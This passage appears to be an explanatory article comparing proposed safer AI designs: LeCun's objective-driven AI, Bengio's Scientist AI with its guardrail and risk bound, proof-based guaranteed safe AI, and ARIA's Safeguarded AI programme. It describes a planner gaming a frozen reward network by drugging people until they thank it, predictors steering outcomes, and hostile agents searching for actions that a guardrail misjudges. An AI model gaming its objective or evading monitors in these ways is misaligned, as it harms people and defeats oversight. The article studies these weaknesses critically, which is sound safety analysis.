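LeCun also suggested cost functions that would make a machine favour human company, praise and joy. Byrnes imagines developers training a network to recognise these from labelled video, then freezing it so that it can't change. A machine could score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Freezing the network would not help, because the planner would still search for situations that the network misjudges. When a reader commented that this seemed to leave the whole alignment problem unsolved, Byrnes agreed that LeCun's paper had made no progress on it.

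Byrnes had to guess at details that LeCun left vague, and his criticism applies more to a general-purpose machine than to a robot that only slices vegetables. A third party's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems. But it concedes that people also mistake flaws in their plans for clever ideas, and calls this problem "unsolved even in humans". It reasonably recommends that machines rely more on scientific theories than on intuitive guesses, and that people and machines keep working out their disagreements, but these measures would not guarantee safety.

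### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid these problems by having a central component, the Predictor, with no task. Given a statement and some context, the Predictor estimates the probability that the statement is true.

A language model learns to continue text, so a false claim that many people repeat becomes a likely answer. Scientist AI would instead treat most of its training text as evidence that somebody said something. It would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate. When a source claims X, the system must include the truth of X among the possible explanations for the claim.

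Suppose the Predictor gives a herbal remedy a 10% chance of curing colds and then reads a seller's claim that it does. Sellers would say so 90% of the time if the remedy worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

The claim is weak evidence because sellers would probably make it anyway. A thousand sellers who copied the same leaflet would add almost nothing.

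This method requires the Predictor to understand "X is true" even in subjects where its training data contain few established facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption for experiments to test, and they have not finished the program that would label the text.

The other part of Bengio's design is consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of what its answers bring about. If a predictor announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Developers who rewarded predictors for published forecasts that came true would therefore favour those that cause what they predict. In Bengio's design, developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data. They may add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but only as one more event to explain. The Predictor can still estimate what would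 happen if someone published its forecast.

Formally, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should leave the training unchanged. This rules out some kinds of steering but not all. In an example from the paper, a number starts at zero and moves up or down at random, and published predictions influence its direction. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer the number towards −5 just as strongly. But it could steer the number towards zero, which stays in the same place when up and down are swapped.

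### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail that withholds any answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if it would add too much risk despite the guardrail, and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

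The predictors that random initialisation could produce are sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C limits how many times training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail wrongly approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes each error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000 errors.

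The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a single misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in a million had learned that flattery never hurts anyone, R could be around one in a million. Bengio and colleagues could answer that such a predictor would score badly in training, which must include questions about harm. But it would score badly on those questions only if the training data showed that flattery can hurt people.

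They acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts a limit on C, and that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Random sampling would not help much, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Researchers could search trained predictors for dangerous ones, but, as with tests of language models, finding none would not prove safety.

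The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, malicious queries, and groups of predictors that interact. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency. It also measures danger by what the available data imply, so a hazard the data do not reveal would not count. A network may also contain knowledge that its stated probabilities do not reflect, a problem Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

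### From predictor to agent

Customers want systems that act. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only answer questions will lose out to agents, which are more useful. Bengio replied in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose an action accordingly. He said the same kind of mathematics would give this agent the same guarantees. The July paper does not prove this, and LawZero (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research.

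A program that picks the most promising action has the same weakness as the robot with the knife, because it will tend to pick actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio wants one model to serve as both agent and guardrail, so that neither learns to trick the other, but a single error in that model could then affect both.

Small risks may also add up. The guardrail limits how much each answer can raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose p is one in a million if the system does nothing, and each action may raise the log-odds by up to 0.01. If 1,000 actions each raise them by the full amount and the increases add up, the total increase is 10. This multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and brings the probability to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to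 later work.

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. He was also sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, since companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to current methods. He has since published it, so a continued lack of interest from companies would be slightly stronger evidence against his suggestion.

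### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

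Suppose an AI controls the heater in a water tank, and the specification requires the water to stay below 90 degrees Celsius. Every minute, a cut-out reads the thermometer and allows heating only if the reading is 80 degrees or less. In the world model, a minute of heating adds at most 6 degrees, and the water cools when the heater is off. Heating that starts at 80 degrees or less can therefore bring the water to at most 86 by the next reading, and above 80 the heater stays off. This proves that water starting below 86 degrees never goes above 86 in the model, whatever the AI decides.

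The main objection is that the proof applies to a model of the tank, not to the tank itself. If limescale makes the thermometer read 15 degrees too low, water at 95 degrees reads as 80, so the heater can come on and boil it. The philosopher James Fetzer made a similar objection to proofs about computer programs in 1988. Thirty years later, an attack called Meltdown showed that many processors let programs read memory that the processors were supposed to protect. A correct proof that a program kept its data secret would not have prevented the attack if it assumed that the processor worked as documented.

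Supporters can answer that engineers should build such errors into the world model. If the cut-out stops heating at a reading of 60 degrees, the water stays at or below 86 even when the thermometer reads 20 degrees too low. But when the thermometer is accurate, the water never gets hotter than 66 degrees, so the safer tank is less useful. Engineers also know roughly how wrong a thermometer can be, but nobody has a comparable model of how a conversation affects a lonely teenager, or a precise specification of how much harm to that teenager is acceptable.

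### What ARIA decided to build

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put this approach into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a £59 million budget and describes the programme's first part as a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The second part would supply the machine learning, and in June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million for it and sought one team to lead the work (*Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

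ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview ARIA published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leader explained that he had come to expect no team would win. Leading AI models had improved so quickly over several generations that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team.

Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme now relies on improvements in the models that critics want to replace.

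### The evidence so far

| | What exists | Ability shown | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective-driven AI** | Research prototypes | Robot arms that move simple objects | None in ordinary use |
| **Scientist AI** | A theory and a set of requirements | None yet for the full design | None |
| **Guaranteed safe AI** | Tools for proofs, and proofs about particular programs | Good in narrow, well-understood tasks | None for general-purpose AI |
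| **Language models** | Products in wide use | Many hours of skilled programming work | Extensive, with serious incidents |

In 2025, researchers at Meta, including LeCun, used a world model called V-JEPA 2 to plan the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed objects. The planner's objective was to match a picture of the goal, so the experiment tested prediction and planning rather than guardrails against harm. AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems and, according to Brown University, has raised over $1 billion. In Brown's report, LeCun says that within five years people might at best be convinced they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

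Wiblin reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million, and a full-scale version of Scientist AI would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small versions and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, which would give quicker results but lose the mathematical guarantees.

None of the three designs has caused a disaster, but nobody has yet given any of them the work that language models do. A fair comparison would test a language model and its proposed replacement on the same job, with the same access and against the same attackers. If the replacement is safer only because it can do less, a company could get some of the same benefit by limiting what its language model does.

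### Language models inside the replacements

Companies may end up combining these designs with language models. LeCun's planner could use one to turn a spoken request into a task objective. LawZero wants its Predictor to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. In the projects that ARIA funds, a language model could write a proof that a much simpler program would then check.

Language models are suited to writing proofs because a sound checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake. The model's unreliability therefore causes delays but doesn't make the system less safe. The model may still prove the wrong thing, so someone has to confirm that the specification describes what people want.

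A language model can safely run a water heater that has a reliable safety cut-out. This example refutes the claim that no product containing a language model can be safe, but it does not refute a claim about agents without outside limits. LeCun could therefore keep his claim, because he does not count a model with an outside checker as a pure language model. His claim would then be a reason to put limits around language models, but not necessarily to abandon them.

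Engineers can find out where a hybrid's safety comes from by imagining its language model replaced with a program that tries to do as much harm as possible. The cut-out would still keep the water below 90 degrees if the thermometer worked, so it provides all of that protection. But a hostile agent behind LawZero's guardrail would search for actions that the Predictor misjudges, so a company using the guardrail would still be relying partly on the agent not to do this.

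Whether Scientist AI counts as a language model depends on how the class is defined. Bengio would build it with the same kind of neural network as a language model and much the same text. He and his colleagues argue that it could in principle also predict the next token, if someone asked it how likely each continuation was. A user with unrestricted access might therefore be able to use it to imitate people. It is a language model if the class is defined by network and data, but not if the class is defined by training to imitate people and earn rewards. Bengio blames that training for the danger, so he can consistently leave Scientist AI out of the class. If it proved both capable and safe, that would be good evidence that the danger comes from how developers train language models, since the network and most of the text would be the same.
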